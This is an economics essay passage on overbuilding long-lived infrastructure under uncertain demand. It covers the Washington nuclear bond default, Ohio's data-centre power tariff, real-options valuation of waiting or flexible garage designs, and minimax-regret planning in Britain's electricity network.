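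Global Crossing, which laid undersea cables, went bankrupt in 2002 even though it had forecast demand fairly accurately. Its business plan assumed that demand would double each year, which was about right, Odlyzko wrote to the NANOG mailing list of network engineers in 2023. But the company also assumed that rivals would struggle to get the special fibre, ships and permits. Rivals got them, encouraged by the myth that demand was growing much faster, and their cables ended the scarcity that Global Crossing had counted on.

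### Five nuclear plants in Washington State

The Washington Public Power Supply System, a consortium of publicly owned utilities, began building one nuclear plant in 1971 and four more in 1975, according to The Bond Buyer's *WPPSS*. The region's main supplier was the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that sells electricity from dams. In June 1976 its head warned local utilities that by mid-1983 it might be unable to meet all their needs, according to Financial History (2022). The consortium issued bonds on behalf of 88 utilities to pay for plants 4 and 5, according to Martorelli (2022).

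The only plant that the consortium finished took 13 years. American utilities were used to demand growing about 7% a year. If demand grows 3% a year instead, after 13 years it is about 40% below a forecast that assumed 7%. Costs also rose. In 1980 the consortium failed to disclose a $4.4 billion budget increase, and some of the utilities had already asked it to study slowing or stopping the work, according to the Los Angeles Times' *WPPSS Probe Ends With No Charges Filed*. In 1982 it cancelled plants 4 and 5 and halted plants 1 and 3. Late demand was only part of the cause. Dingell (1989), a letter from a congressman to the securities regulator, blames cost overruns, the consortium's inability to sell more bonds, and growing doubt that anyone needed the power.

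The utilities' customers were originally supposed to pay for plants 4 and 5. OPALCO, a small electric cooperative, estimated its share at $45 million over 30 years, which would have raised its members' rates by 60%. It filed for bankruptcy protection at the end of 1982. In June 1983, the Washington Supreme Court ruled that the state's public utilities had never had the authority to sign the agreements, and that the agreements created no duty to pay for a cancelled plant, according to Financial History. The utilities stopped paying and the consortium defaulted. Bondholders recovered about 10 cents on the dollar, according to The Bond Buyer. Time's *Whoops! A $2 Billion Blunder* reports that many bondholders were retirees who had thought the bonds were safe, and that some bonds that had cost $5,000 in 1981 were selling for as little as $700.

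Investors in plants 1 and 3 kept receiving their money, although the consortium never finished those plants either. Bonneville had agreed to cover most of that debt, so its electricity customers paid. The consortium had relied on much the same forecasts for all four plants, but households bore the loss on plants 1 and 3 while bondholders bore it on the other two, because the contracts behind the bonds were different.

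Plant 2 opened in 1984 and still runs. The consortium, now called Energy Northwest, supplies more than 1.5 million customers. The other four plants never produced electricity, and the site of two of them became a business park.

### Power for AI data centres

*Comparative Analysis of Large Load Interconnection Requirements Across U.S. Transmission Entities* (Zahedi and Anilkumar, 2026) cites a projection that American data centres could use between 325 and 580 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2028. The difference equals the output of about 29 large nuclear reactors running all year. That is a wide range for a date only two years away, and power lines take years to build and last for decades.

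Adding up local forecasts can overstate demand. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) explains that several developers may ask to connect competing sites, and that the same AI demand may appear in the plans of several regions. If a developer asks five utilities for 1,000 megawatts (MW) each but builds on only one site, the five forecasts together overstate its demand by 4,000 MW.

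Ohio has gone further than most states in testing such requests. In March 2023 AEP Ohio, the state's largest utility, stopped signing contracts with new data centres around Columbus. More than 50 customers had asked for over 30,000 MW in an area where demand had peaked at about 4,000 MW. The area imports its power, and the company's engineers had found that even a fraction of the new demand would overload the lines. AEP Ohio conceded that much of the 30,000 MW might never be needed.

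In May 2024 the company proposed special terms for data centres, and by October the parties had formed two camps with rival settlements. AEP Ohio's had the support of the regulator's staff and the state's consumer advocate. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, a Meta subsidiary and two groups representing manufacturers and other large power users backed the other. In July 2025 the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio adopted AEP Ohio's version almost unchanged. Its order, which Walmart (2025) attached to a filing in Florida, compares the two:

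| | Adopted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | New data centres above 25 MW | Any new customer above 50 MW, if the utility proves that lines are short |
| Minimum monthly bill | Up to 85% of contracted power | Up to 75–85%, lower for longer contracts |
| Leaving early | Five years after the ramp-up, for three years' minimum charges | After year 5 for one year's charges, or after year 7 or 9 for nothing |
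| Share of power a customer may pass to another | 25% | 50% |

Suppose a developer contracts for 200 MW and ends up using 80. After a ramp-up of up to four years, during which the minimum charge is lower, it pays for 170 MW every month for another eight years. The developer can first leave when three years remain on the contract, but the exit fee is three years of minimum charges, so leaving early saves it none of those charges. A developer that forecasts its needs accurately pays the same rates as any other large customer.

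Developers also have to control the site and pay for a study costing between $10,000 and $100,000. Only about 13,000 MW of projects paid for the study, according to The Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026). The small fee and proof of a site removed more than half the requests, though the contract that would follow may also have deterred developers. By February 2026 developers had signed for 5,642 MW, according to New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts 'right-sized load' as data center pipeline shrinks further*. An AEP Ohio executive told E&E News, in *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs*, that the rules were meant to screen out "tire kickers".

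The remaining forecast was still too high. In September 2025, AEP took 85% of the 13,000 MW and asked the regional grid operator to add 11,100 MW to its forecast (AEP, 2025). Taking 85% of the contracts signed by February gives about 4,800 MW. Manufacturers had accused the company of counting "paper demand" and put the excess at 3,300 MW or more, according to Energy Central's *Manufacturers say AEP Ohio still inflating data center demand after halving forecast*. Based on the contracts signed so far, the excess was about 6,300 MW.

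These totals don't show how many of the missing projects were speculative and how many were real ones that went to another state. The data-centre firms had warned that strict terms would drive investors away.

### Objections to the Ohio rule

Data-centre firms objected mainly that the rule applied only to them. Lucas Fykes of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, said that no industry should be "singled out for disparate rate treatment", according to Power Magazine's *Regulator Approves AEP Ohio's Landmark Data Center Tariff*. Meta's subsidiary complained that AEP Ohio had justified the rule with a one-page summary of three scenarios. The commission answered that data centres, unlike a mix of factories, could all reduce their demand at once after a breakthrough in efficiency or a fall in the AI market, and that other local industries would be too small to make up for it.

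Manufacturers think the rule helps the utility more than its customers. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *AEP Hits Record Earnings, Data Center Tariff Positions AEP for Even More* (2025) cites testimony from the association's expert that the rule could "create several billion dollars in new costs to customers". It also reports that AEP has told investors the contractual minimums are raising its revenue. The association is an interested party, but the conflict of interest it describes is real. A regulated utility earns a return on what it builds, so it gains from a high forecast as long as someone else pays if the forecast is wrong. The association appealed to the Ohio Supreme Court in November 2025.

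The state's consumer advocate, the Ohio Consumers' Counsel, took the other side and filed a brief defending the rule in March 2026 (Scioto Post, *Battle at the Supreme Court*, 2026). But a week later its head, Maureen Willis, said that a separate decision on AEP Ohio's rates would make customers pay more (WYSU, *State utilities commission approves AEP Ohio rate changes*, 2026). The minimum charges also don't limit the price of electricity itself, which data centres can push up for everyone. In August 2026 the commission ordered AEP Ohio to protect other customers from that effect too (PUCO, 2026).

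Two groups that buy power wholesale for small-town utilities and rural cooperatives preferred the adopted settlement but found that nothing in it guarantees the minimum charges and exit fees will go towards the cost of unused long-distance lines, which wholesale buyers help to pay for. The commission replied that this was outside its authority. Federal regulators could act, and in June 2026 they ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their terms for large customers, but no national rule exists yet, according to *A Critical Review of Grid Integration Challenges and Flexibility Opportunities* (2026).

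Other states are adopting similar terms. Georgia lets its main utility sign 15-year contracts with minimum bills for customers above 100 MW. *Large-load tariffs increasingly rely on upfront payments, exit fees, ramp schedules* (Martucci, 2026) reports that such rules have multiplied since early 2025.

### What decides the loss

A long-lived asset gives late demand more time to arrive. Fibre lasts for decades, so cables could sit dark for seven years and still have most of their working life ahead. Data-centre chips could not, because newer ones overtake them within a few years. But someone also has to keep paying for a long-lived asset long after the forecast and the contract have run out. If regulators spread the cost of a power line evenly over 40 years, customers still owe 70% of it after 12 years, when the longest initial contract under the Ohio rule ends. Entergy's customers in Louisiana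 will also have costs left to pay when Meta's first contract ends.

An owner can limit the loss if somebody else can use the asset. Fibre carries any kind of data, unlike the roadside radios that worked with only one standard. A half-built reactor is useless until someone spends billions more to finish it. AEP Ohio argued that Indiana utilities, which own power plants, could sell spare electricity on the market if they overbuilt, but that a utility with spare power lines has nothing to sell. A spare line can still serve new customers, but only in the same area.

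Debt affects whether the original developer still owns the asset when demand arrives. Suppose the taxis for the $20 million charging depot in the earlier example come in year 10. The developer has put in $6 million and borrowed the rest at 6%, so it pays $840,000 a year in interest while earning nothing. In year 7 it runs out of money, and the lender takes the depot and sells it. A buyer who expects the taxis in year 20 and wants an 8% return will pay $8.3 million. The lender loses $5.7 million, and the developer loses its $6 million as well as the $5.9 million it has paid in interest. The taxis arrive three years later, which means the depot was worth $18.9 million when the buyer bought it. Without debt, the developer would still have lost money because the depot opened ten years too soon, but it would have kept 40 years of income.

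Contracts determine who pays for any remaining loss. Fibre companies had no captive customers, so their shareholders and lenders paid. Utilities do, and unless a contract assigns the cost elsewhere, a regulator can add the cost of an idle plant to everyone's bills. The Ohio rule makes data centres pay first, but only while their contracts last and if they have the money, so it also requires collateral from customers with weak credit ratings. The Washington bondholders also thought they were protected by a contract, but a court found that it did not bind most of the parties that had signed it.

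### The overbuilding that nobody studies

Defaults attract journalists, lawsuits and official inquiries, but hardly anyone writes about a utility that builds too early and sees demand catch up in five years. If 100 utilities built early and 90 recovered their money while ten defaulted, someone who read only about the ten would conclude that building early always fails. Firms can learn from famous failures how a loss gets divided, but can't use them to estimate how likely a loss is.

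Washington State has its own example of overbuilding that worked. In the 1930s, critics of the Grand Coulee Dam said nobody would buy all its electricity. The dam began generating in 1941, and wartime aluminium smelters and aircraft factories soon needed the power. Bonneville, the agency that sold that power, also warned of a shortage in 1976, and its planners had good reason to think demand would catch up again. But the dam's success depended on a war that the dam's planners had not forecast, and the federal government, which paid for it, was able to wait for demand.

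Estimating how often early building pays off requires a list of projects drawn up before their outcomes were known. Such a list may soon exist for data centres. Howland (2026) reports in *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* that in October 2026 the US Energy Department asked for a way to track whether each project enters service or is "delayed, reduced, or cancelled", so that the customers responsible can pay for the power plants built for them. AEP expects the new Ohio data centres to start drawing power in 2031 and to keep growing until 2035, so it will be about a decade before anyone can compare the power they signed for with the power they used.

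## How much is it worth paying to wait or to stay flexible?

AEP Ohio will not know how much power its new data centre customers need until the 2030s, but it has to build the lines before then. Garage developers and law firms can often choose to wait for better information, or to pay extra now for a building they can change later. Economists have methods for estimating what each option is worth.

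The method comes from finance, where a *call option* gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price. A firm that owns an empty site has a similar right to build on it. Geltner and de Neufville (2012) explain in *Uncertainty, Flexibility, Valuation and Design* that the value of vacant land is essentially the value of that right.

### Waiting for news

Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, imagines a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will rise to $150 or fall to $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At a 10% discount rate, a firm that builds today pays $800 for sales with an expected present value of $1,100, so the NPV is $300.

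A firm that waits a year can choose to build only if the price has gone up. Half the time the price rises, and the firm pays $800 for sales worth $1,650, a gain of $850. Otherwise it doesn't build. The average gain is $425, which is worth $386 today. That is $86 more than the firm would gain by building now, even though it loses a year of sales by waiting.

The usual NPV calculation compares building now with never building, so it ignores the option of building next year. If the factory cost less than $642, or the probability of the higher price were above 88%, the firm should still build at once, because waiting would lose more in sales than the firm could gain from what it learned.

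The same reasoning applies to the $20 million garage, which loses $0.5 million on average across three possible dates for self-driving taxis to end parking demand: year 10, 25 or 40. Suppose the developer can hold the site for three years at no cost and will know the right date by then. If it is year 10, the developer builds nothing. If it is year 25 or 40, the developer builds, for an NPV at that point of $0.4 million or $3.6 million. Averaged over the three dates and discounted back three years, the opportunity is worth $1.0 million.

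The value of waiting depends on how soon the developer learns when the taxis will arrive. Suppose instead that it waits ten years and learns only that they have not arrived yet. It still can't tell whether they will come in year 25 or year 40, and a garage built then would lose about $0.2 million on average, so waiting would have gained the developer nothing.

### The hurdle

McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, replaced the single piece of news with a project value that changes continuously. In their model, a firm can pay a fixed, sunk cost C at any time for a project whose receipts are worth V today. V grows at an average rate of g a year but moves unpredictably around that path. Its *volatility*, σ, is the standard deviation of its yearly percentage changes. The firm discounts at a rate r, which must be higher than g because otherwise the firm would do better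 to wait forever.

The best rule is to wait until V reaches a hurdle, V*:

V* = C × b/(b − 1), where b is the positive solution of ½σ²b(b − 1) + gb − r = 0.

The number b measures how much delay costs. Dixit, Pindyck and Sodal (1997), in *A Markup Interpretation of Optimal Rules for Irreversible Investment*, explain that a firm that sets a higher target makes a larger profit, V* − C, but waits longer for it. A dollar received when the project's value first climbs from V to V* is worth (V/V*)^b dollars today, so raising the target by 1% cuts the present value of each dollar by about b%. The same rise increases the profit by about V*/(V* − C) per cent. At the best target, the two percentages are equal, and rearranging that equation gives the formula. A monopolist setting a price faces a similar trade-off, because a higher margin means fewer sales.

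With a 10% discount rate, 2.5% growth and 20% volatility, the equation becomes 0.02b² + 0.005b − 0.10 = 0. Its positive solution is b = 2.11, and the hurdle is 2.11/1.11, or about 1.9 times cost. A firm should not spend $20 million until the project is worth about $38 million. The hurdle depends heavily on volatility:

| Volatility | b | Value needed, as a multiple of cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.00 | 1.33 |
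| 10% | 2.90 | 1.53 |
| 20% | 2.11 | 1.90 |
| 30% | 1.73 | 2.37 |

Even with no volatility, the hurdle is above cost because the project's value, V, grows while the firm keeps its money. McDonald and Siegel found that the hurdle is exactly twice the cost when V has no expected growth and σ² equals the discount rate. In the published version, McDonald and Siegel (1986) reached about the same figure for risk-averse, diversified investors.

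For the garage, I use the 8% rate from the earlier calculations, no growth and 20% volatility. Building now is then worthwhile only if the garage is worth at least 1.64 times its cost, or $32.8 million. Fifty years of parking receipts are worth only $24.5 million, so the developer should wait, even though the NPV is $4.5 million. By the formula, the right to build later is worth $6.0 million, which is $1.5 million more than the developer would gain by building today. The garage would need to earn about $2.7 million a year, not $2 million, to justify building now.

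These hurdles are high partly because, in the model, the firm can wait forever without losing the opportunity. They are most useful as a warning that an NPV slightly above zero is a weak reason to make an irreversible investment.

### A yearly chance of obsolescence

A garage's value may drift up and down with the local economy, but self-driving taxis could end its income altogether. McDonald and Siegel covered this case by letting a project's value drop to zero at a random date. They showed that a yearly chance h of such a drop has the same effect as adding h to the discount rate r. An income of $1 a year for ever is worth 1/r without the risk and 1/(r + h) with it, because the chance that the asset is still in use shrinks each year, just as discounting shrinks the value of a future dollar.

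This gives a quick way to turn a timeline into a price. The AI experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey put the chance of AGI at roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. A constant chance of 2% a year from the end of 2026 would give 23%, 38% and 55%, which is close. The Metaculus forecasts, with even odds by 2033, are nearer to 10% a year. Neither group was forecasting parking demand, but suppose, harshly, that an asset lost all its income on the day AGI arrived:

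| Yearly chance that income ends | Value of $1 a year at 8% | Value of $2 million a year | NPV of the $20 million garage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $12.50 | $25.0 million | +$5.0 million |
| 2% | $10.00 | $20.0 million | 0 |
| 10% | $5.56 | $11.1 million | −$8.9 million |

The first NPV is higher than the earlier $4.5 million because the formula leaves out the garage's 50-year limit. The garage breaks even at a risk of about 2% a year, so a developer who believes the slower forecast has almost no margin, and one who believes the faster forecast should not build.

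The shortcut's weakness is that it applies the same risk to every year. Robotaxis cannot empty every garage next year, since they now drive perhaps one mile in 7,000. If the garage is safe for ten years and then faces a 10% yearly risk, its receipts are worth $18.8 million, not the $11.1 million the shortcut gives. A firm that thinks its demand date is some way off should therefore value the early years separately.

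A chance of obsolescence also makes waiting less valuable, because the opportunity may disappear before the firm uses it. With the 10% discount rate, 2.5% growth and 20% volatility from before, a 2% yearly risk lowers the hurdle from 1.90 to 1.75 times cost, and a 10% risk lowers it to 1.49. But the same risk makes future income worth less, so the first-year income needed to justify a $20 million project rises from $2.8 million with no risk to $3.3 million at 2% and $5.2 million at 10%. Faster timelines therefore give firms less reason to wait and leave fewer projects worth building.

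### Building small with strong columns

An owner who can't wait may be able to build less now and add more later. De Neufville and colleagues studied a garage that shows what this can be worth. The six-level design that had looked best was worth $6.24 million when demand was assumed to be fixed, but $2.87 million once demand could vary.

The model covers a parking garage over 20 years at a 12% discount rate. Each level holds 200 cars. Demand starts at 750 spaces and is expected to grow by 750 a decade. Each space in use earns $10,000 a year, each space built costs $2,000 a year to run, and the land costs $3.6 million a year.

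They then tried four levels with columns strong enough for more, at 5% extra on the construction cost. The model adds a level whenever demand has exceeded capacity for two years running. In millions of dollars:

| | Six levels, fixed | Four levels, expandable |
|---|---|---|
| Construction cost at the start | 22.74 | 14.48 |
| Average NPV | 2.87 | 5.12 |
| Worst outcome | −24.68 | −12.62 |
| Best outcome | 13.78 | 14.80 |

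The stronger columns cost about $0.7 million. After that cost, the expandable garage is worth $2.2 million more on average than the best fixed design, which has five levels. The developer could therefore have paid up to $2.9 million for the columns, or about 21% of the construction cost, before the fixed garage became the better choice.

Some of the gain comes from a generous assumption. In the scenario printed in full, adding a fifth level later costs $4.26 million, the same as the model charges for building it at the start. A real owner would have to build above parked cars and bring a contractor back to the site. The 12% discount rate also favors any delay in spending. And the forecast has demand rising steadily, so the owner usually gets to use the option. If the main fear is that taxis will empty the garage, the benefit of the design is the $8.3 million the owner doesn't spend at the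 start, and the extra strength in the columns may never be needed.

### The break-even for a convertible garage

A garage that can be converted to flats or offices protects its owner against falling demand for parking. CBRE reported a 17% premium for building one, or $3,570 a space on a garage costing $21,000 a space. The owner pays the premium during construction but saves nothing until the conversion, so the saving must also cover what that money could have earned in the meantime. At an 8% annual return, converting in year 10 must save about $7,700 a space ($3,570 × 1.08¹⁰) compared with demolishing an ordinary garage and building again. Converting in year 25 must save about $24,400.

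Those savings are possible but hard to achieve. If building costs rise 3% a year, a structure that costs $21,000 a space today will cost about $28,000 in year 10 and $44,000 in year 25. The conversion would have to save 27% of the cost of a new structure in year 10, and 56% in year 25. If the owner sees only a 50% chance of ever converting, both percentages double.

Planning on an average date is a mistake here too, but in the other direction. Suppose demand is equally likely to end in year 10, 25 or 40. A developer who plans on year 25 needs a saving of $24,400 to justify the option. A developer who values the option at each date and averages the results needs only $16,300, because most of the option's value comes from the chance of using it early.

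Using the obsolescence rate gives a similar answer. If r is the discount rate and h is the yearly chance that demand ends, a dollar saved on the day it ends is worth h/(r + h) today. At an 8% discount rate, that is 20 cents if the yearly chance is 2% and 56 cents if it is 10%. To justify the premium, conversion must then save about $17,900 or $6,400 a space, respectively. A faster timeline therefore makes the premium easier to justify but the garage itself harder to justify. At a 10% yearly chance, the $20 million garage would be worth building only if conversion saved about $23,000 a space, which is more than each space cost to build.

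### Rivals who build first

All these calculations assume that a firm can wait without a competitor taking its place. Pindyck accepts that this is sometimes false. If a market has room for only one garage and a competitor is about to build, the developer has no option to wait, and the ordinary NPV rule applies.

More often, competitors gradually reduce the value of an opportunity, and the formula can represent this as slower growth. If rivals turn the 2.5% annual growth into a 2.5% annual decline, the hurdle falls from 1.90 to 1.38 times cost, so waiting is still worth something, but much less.

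Researchers have tried to model rivals' reactions in full by combining real options with game theory. *What Is Not a Real Option* (Adner and Levinthal, 2004) argues that the results depend heavily on numbers that firms can't estimate accurately for many important opportunities. A developer worried about rivals may do better to pay for flexibility than to wait, because an expandable garage can open now and hold its place in the market.

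### Volatility that nobody can measure

A firm can look up its borrowing rate, but it has to estimate how much a project's value will swing. Adner and Levinthal list this volatility among four inputs that are especially hard to pin down for a strategic opportunity, along with the asset's value, the cost of using the option and its expiry date. Pindyck points out that there is also no theory for choosing the right discount rate if no traded asset moves with the project's value.

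For buildings, the problem is smaller than it was. Geltner and de Neufville argue that large databases of property sales now let analysts estimate how much prices swing. They also cite several careful studies in which the options model generally fits actual land prices and development. They put those estimates into a simulation, much like the garage spreadsheet, that engineers can follow more easily than the formula.

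I think this answers only half the objection. Past sales can show how much office values swing with interest rates and local employment, but they include no example of software taking over most office work, so they can't be used to estimate h. A firm can still try several values, as in the tables above, and see whether its decision changes. The garage fails the hurdle at both 20% and 10% volatility (where the hurdle is $25.7 million at 10%), so the developer doesn't need to settle that argument. When the decision does change with the inputs and the firm trusts none of them, it needs a rule that works without probabilities.

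### Options that nobody uses

Flexibility is worth paying for only if the firm later acts on it, and Adner and Levinthal argue that many firms don't. Splitting an investment into small payments limits the loss only if the firm stops when the news is bad. Managers find that hard because nobody can prove that a project would fail if it had more time and money, the people running it have careers tied to it, and it usually has no expiry date. At one technology company, managers kept a "death row" of projects that they had formally agreed to end but that kept surviving.

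McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow reply in *Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity* that abandoning a project is only one kind of flexibility, since firms can also change its size or put it to another use. They see a failure to stop as bad management, which a firm can correct, and not as a flaw in the theory. This is a fair defence of the theory, but a firm that knows it is bad at stopping should still pay less for the right to stop. If it would stop only half the time that it should, the option is worth about half as much.

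Buildings suffer less from this problem, as Adner and Levinthal suggest, because the choices are few and clear in advance. Some owners do use the options they paid for. In *Vertical phasing as a corporate real estate strategy and development option*, Guma, Pearson and colleagues (2009) studied four North American buildings designed so that storeys could be added later. A health insurer in Chicago finished a 30-storey headquarters in 1997 that was strong enough to go higher, and in 2010 it completed 24 more storeys on top of the occupied building, according to the architects, Goettsch Partners. Tufts University finished ten storeys of a dental school in Boston in 1973 and began adding five more in 2007. It had planned to add six, but building codes had changed.

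In the third case, a developer in Vancouver began a 33-storey office tower in 2001, saw the market weaken, and in January 2002 used the flexibility in the design to stop at 21 floors. It started building the remaining floors three years later, and tenants moved in during 2007. Citigroup had not yet expanded its building in New York when the study came out.

These four cases can't show how often owners use such options, because the researchers looked for successful examples. But it helped that each owner started by securing the right to build higher. Chicago's planning commissioner signed a letter, and Citigroup earned permanent rights by paying for subway improvements. AvalonBay, by contrast, would still have to ask Los Angeles for permission to convert its garage.

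The Chicago option also was not profitable at market rents. The extra floors made sense only because the insurer put a high value on keeping its staff in one building near the commuter trains. A landlord who lets space to anyone lacks that reason and should be more careful about paying for strong columns.

### When waiting teaches nothing

The case for waiting depends on news arriving whether or not the firm invests. This is true for the garage, because a developer learns nothing about self-driving taxis by building it. In much research, though, a firm has to invest to get the news. A drug company finds out whether a drug works only by running the trials, and it can stop if they fail.

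Crouzet and Eberly show in *R&D Uncertainty and Cycles* that the effect of uncertainty on investment depends on its source. When costs change for outside reasons, such as wages or material prices, more uncertainty makes a firm delay. When a firm can learn the cost only by spending, more uncertainty makes it start sooner. In the simplest version of their model, with no discounting, a firm should begin a project whose expected cost is up to 1 + ½σ² times its payoff. At 40% volatility (σ = 0.4), it should start even if the expected cost is 8% more than the payoff, because it can quit if the early results are bad.

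American data fit this idea. Since 1950, business spending on research has moved with the economy much less closely (a correlation of 0.45) than spending on buildings and equipment has (0.73). Other economists explain the same steadiness by the cost of changing research budgets quickly, so the data cannot show which explanation is right.

A law firm deciding about AI faces both kinds of uncertainty. It can learn how good the next models are by reading the news, but it has to try them to learn how its own lawyers would use them. Tewari, who works for an investor in AI companies, bases his comparison of installing, piloting and waiting on this difference.

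The model has two dates. A firm that installs on the first date earns money at once but may be stuck with a system that captures only part of later improvements in AI. A firm that waits until the second date sees how far AI has come and installs only if doing so is profitable. A pilot earns nothing but makes the firm better at using later AI.

To make Tewari's units concrete, suppose installation costs $2 million and a pilot costs $120,000. The value of each choice, in thousands of dollars, is then:

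| Expected improvement in AI | Share of it that a system installed now captures | Install now | Pilot | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 80% | 54 | −103 | 0 |
| 80% | 20% | −98 | 117 | 14 |
| 80% | 80% | 358 | 117 | 14 |
| 140% | 20% | 16 | 726 | 160 |
| 140% | 90% | 947 | 726 | 160 |

When AI is improving quickly and an early system can't keep up, a pilot is worth much more than a full installation now. Faster expected progress can therefore be a reason to delay full installation. If the firm can easily swap in newer models, installing now is the better choice. When progress becomes more uncertain but its average stays the same, the value of piloting and waiting rises, while the value of installing now doesn't change.

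The pilot's value depends heavily on Tewari's illustrative assumption that it raises the firm's skill by half. That is twice the gain from a full installation, which costs nearly 17 times as much. If the pilot taught only as much as the installation, its value in the second row would fall from $117,000 to about −$45,000, and the firm should wait. The most the firm should pay for the pilot would fall from $223,000 to about $62,000.

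A law firm can't look up how much it will learn from a pilot, but before starting one it can decide which skills its lawyers should gain that would apply to any product, and which results would lead it to install a system or give up.

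## How can a firm choose without trusting the probabilities?

The value of waiting or building flexibly depends on how likely each arrival date is, and the owners of a garage may disagree about that. If one expects self-driving taxis within ten years and another expects them in forty, averaging their views will satisfy neither. They can instead compare how badly each design could turn out.

Leonard Savage, an American statistician and the father of the Savage who named the flaw of averages, discussed a rule for this in *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951). It uses *regret*, the gap between what a choice yields in a scenario and what the best choice for that scenario would have yielded. *Minimax regret* means picking the choice whose largest regret is smallest. Here are made-up payoffs for three garages, in millions of dollars:

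| Design | Payoff if taxis come early | Payoff if taxis come late | Regret if early | Regret if late | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-size | 2 | 12 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Convertible | 6 | 10 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Half-size | 7 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

If taxis come early, the half-size garage is the best of the three, and a developer who built the full-size one earns $5 million less than the half-size one would have earned. The convertible garage is never the best design, but its largest regret is only $2 million, so a developer following the rule builds it.

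The same design has the highest expected value over a wide range of probabilities. If p is the chance that taxis come early, the expected value is 12 − 10p for the full-size garage, 10 − 4p for the convertible and 6 + p for the half-size. The convertible has the highest value when p is between about 33% and 80%, so two partners who put the chance at 40% and 70% can both choose it without agreeing on the probability.

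Outside that range, the convertible is still close to the best option. At a 25% chance of early arrival, it is worth $9.0 million on average, against $9.5 million for the full-size garage. Its average shortfall can't exceed $2 million at any probability, because that is its largest shortfall in any one scenario.

A more pessimistic developer could ignore regret and choose the design with the best worst-case payoff. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, explain why this works badly. If a deep recession would ruin every design, the choice would depend only on payoffs in the recession, even if the designs differed by only a few dollars there. Regret gives weight to a scenario only where the choice makes a difference. In their tests on random problems with three choices and two equally likely scenarios, the regret rule led to costs about 4% lower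 on average than the worst-case rule.

### A design that nobody builds

Suppose someone proposes a fourth use for the site, a taxi charging depot that pays $14 million if the taxis come early and nothing if they come late. The best payoff in the early scenario doubles to $14 million, which adds $7 million to every garage's regret there. The largest regrets are now $12 million for the full-size garage, $8 million for the convertible, $7 million for the half-size and $12 million for the depot. Adding the depot switches the rule's choice to the half-size garage, even though the depot itself isn't chosen.

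The new answer is also poor, because when the depot is an option, the half-size garage is never the best choice on average, whatever the probability of early arrival.

Minimax regret lacks what economists call *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, so adding an option that nobody chooses can reverse the choice between two others. In the example with the original three garages, a dishonest contractor who wanted to build the full-size one could exploit this by proposing a giant garage that would earn $20 million if taxis came late and lose $10 million if they came early. The full-size garage's largest regret would then be $8 million, the smallest of the four. Anderson and Zachary prove that someone can do this for any option that is the outright best in at least one scenario.

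Britain's electricity system operator used the rule for years. NESO's *Network Options Assessment Methodology Review* defends it by arguing that an option that would have been best in some scenario is relevant because a planner who passed it up would regret it. Adding an option that is not the best in any scenario changes nothing. This reasonably describes how people feel about missed chances, but a garage's shareholders receive the same money from the convertible design whether or not someone once proposed a depot.

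One fix is to measure regret against the median option in each scenario instead of the best, because a single extreme proposal shifts the median much less than it shifts the best. With the garage figures, this method leads to choosing the convertible whether or not the depot is included.

The rule can also give a different answer when a firm considers two projects together. Suppose a firm owns two identical garages, and upgrading either one wastes $3 million if taxis come late and saves $4 million if they come early. If the firm considers each garage separately, its largest regret is $3 million for upgrading and $4 million for not upgrading, so it upgrades both. If it considers them together, its largest regret is $4 million for upgrading one, $6 million for both and $8 million for neither, so it upgrades only one. Anderson and Zachary treat this inconsistency as a flaw. A cautious firm might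 see upgrading only one as sensible hedging, but it should know that the answer depends on how it groups its decisions.

### One unlikely scenario

The second main objection is that one extreme scenario can decide the result. The example of the three garages could include a future in which taxis never come and the shopping centre doubles in size, so that the full-size garage pays $20 million, the convertible $13 million and the half-size $6 million. The convertible's largest regret would then rise to $7 million, while the full-size garage's would stay at $5 million. The rule would switch to the full-size garage even if everyone thought the new future had one chance in a thousand.

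The problem is easiest to see when a planner chooses an amount, such as how many parking spaces or power stations to build. Zachary (2016), in *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty*, proved that two extreme scenarios then determine the least-worst-regret choice, provided that each scenario's costs rise at an increasing rate as the amount moves away from the best one for that scenario. Changing the other scenarios doesn't affect the choice unless one becomes more extreme than those two.

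His example was the 2015 recommendation on how much generating capacity Britain should buy for the winter of 2019–20. The planners considered 19 scenarios, and two of the minor ones, a cold winter with high demand and a future with low demand, determined the answer of 47.8 gigawatts. When Zachary gave the scenarios equal probabilities instead, he got between 47.7 and 48.1 gigawatts, depending on which he included. The rule gave a similar answer that year because the scenarios lay fairly evenly between the two extremes. A firm with three or four hand-picked AI scenarios can't count on such an even spread.

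### Britain's electricity network

The operator, formerly part of National Grid and now a public body called NESO, also used the rule, which it called *least-worst regret*, to decide which power lines to upgrade. When a line is full, the operator has to pay some generators to produce less and others to produce more. An upgrade reduces those payments but may take many years to build.

Each year the planners worked out the best set of upgrades for each of four scenarios. An upgrade was urgent if at least one scenario required it by the earliest date it could be ready. For the urgent upgrades, the planners compared spending in the coming year with delaying, and chose the combination whose largest regret across the scenarios was smallest. Of the 136 proposals they assessed in 2022, 112 belonged to the best plan in at least one scenario, according to ESO's *Network Options Assessment* (2022).

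Deciding one year at a time limits the regret from spending too early to one year's budget. Suppose a line needs £5 million of design work next year, and a year's delay would cost £60 million in payments to generators if demand grew quickly. Under the rule, the planner goes ahead with the design work. A few years later the line needs £300 million of construction but is still not needed in one scenario, so the planner waits. NESO admits that its process can start projects readily but be slow to finish them, and that it relies on the assumption that planners will largely know within a year which scenario they are in.

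In September 2016 the energy regulator, Ofgem, asked the operator to review the method because it worried that a single scenario with rapid growth in green energy, Gone Green, could make the operator build too early. NESO accepted that the rule can favour building too early. An unnecessary line can waste no more than it costs, but the cost of having too few lines has no such limit.

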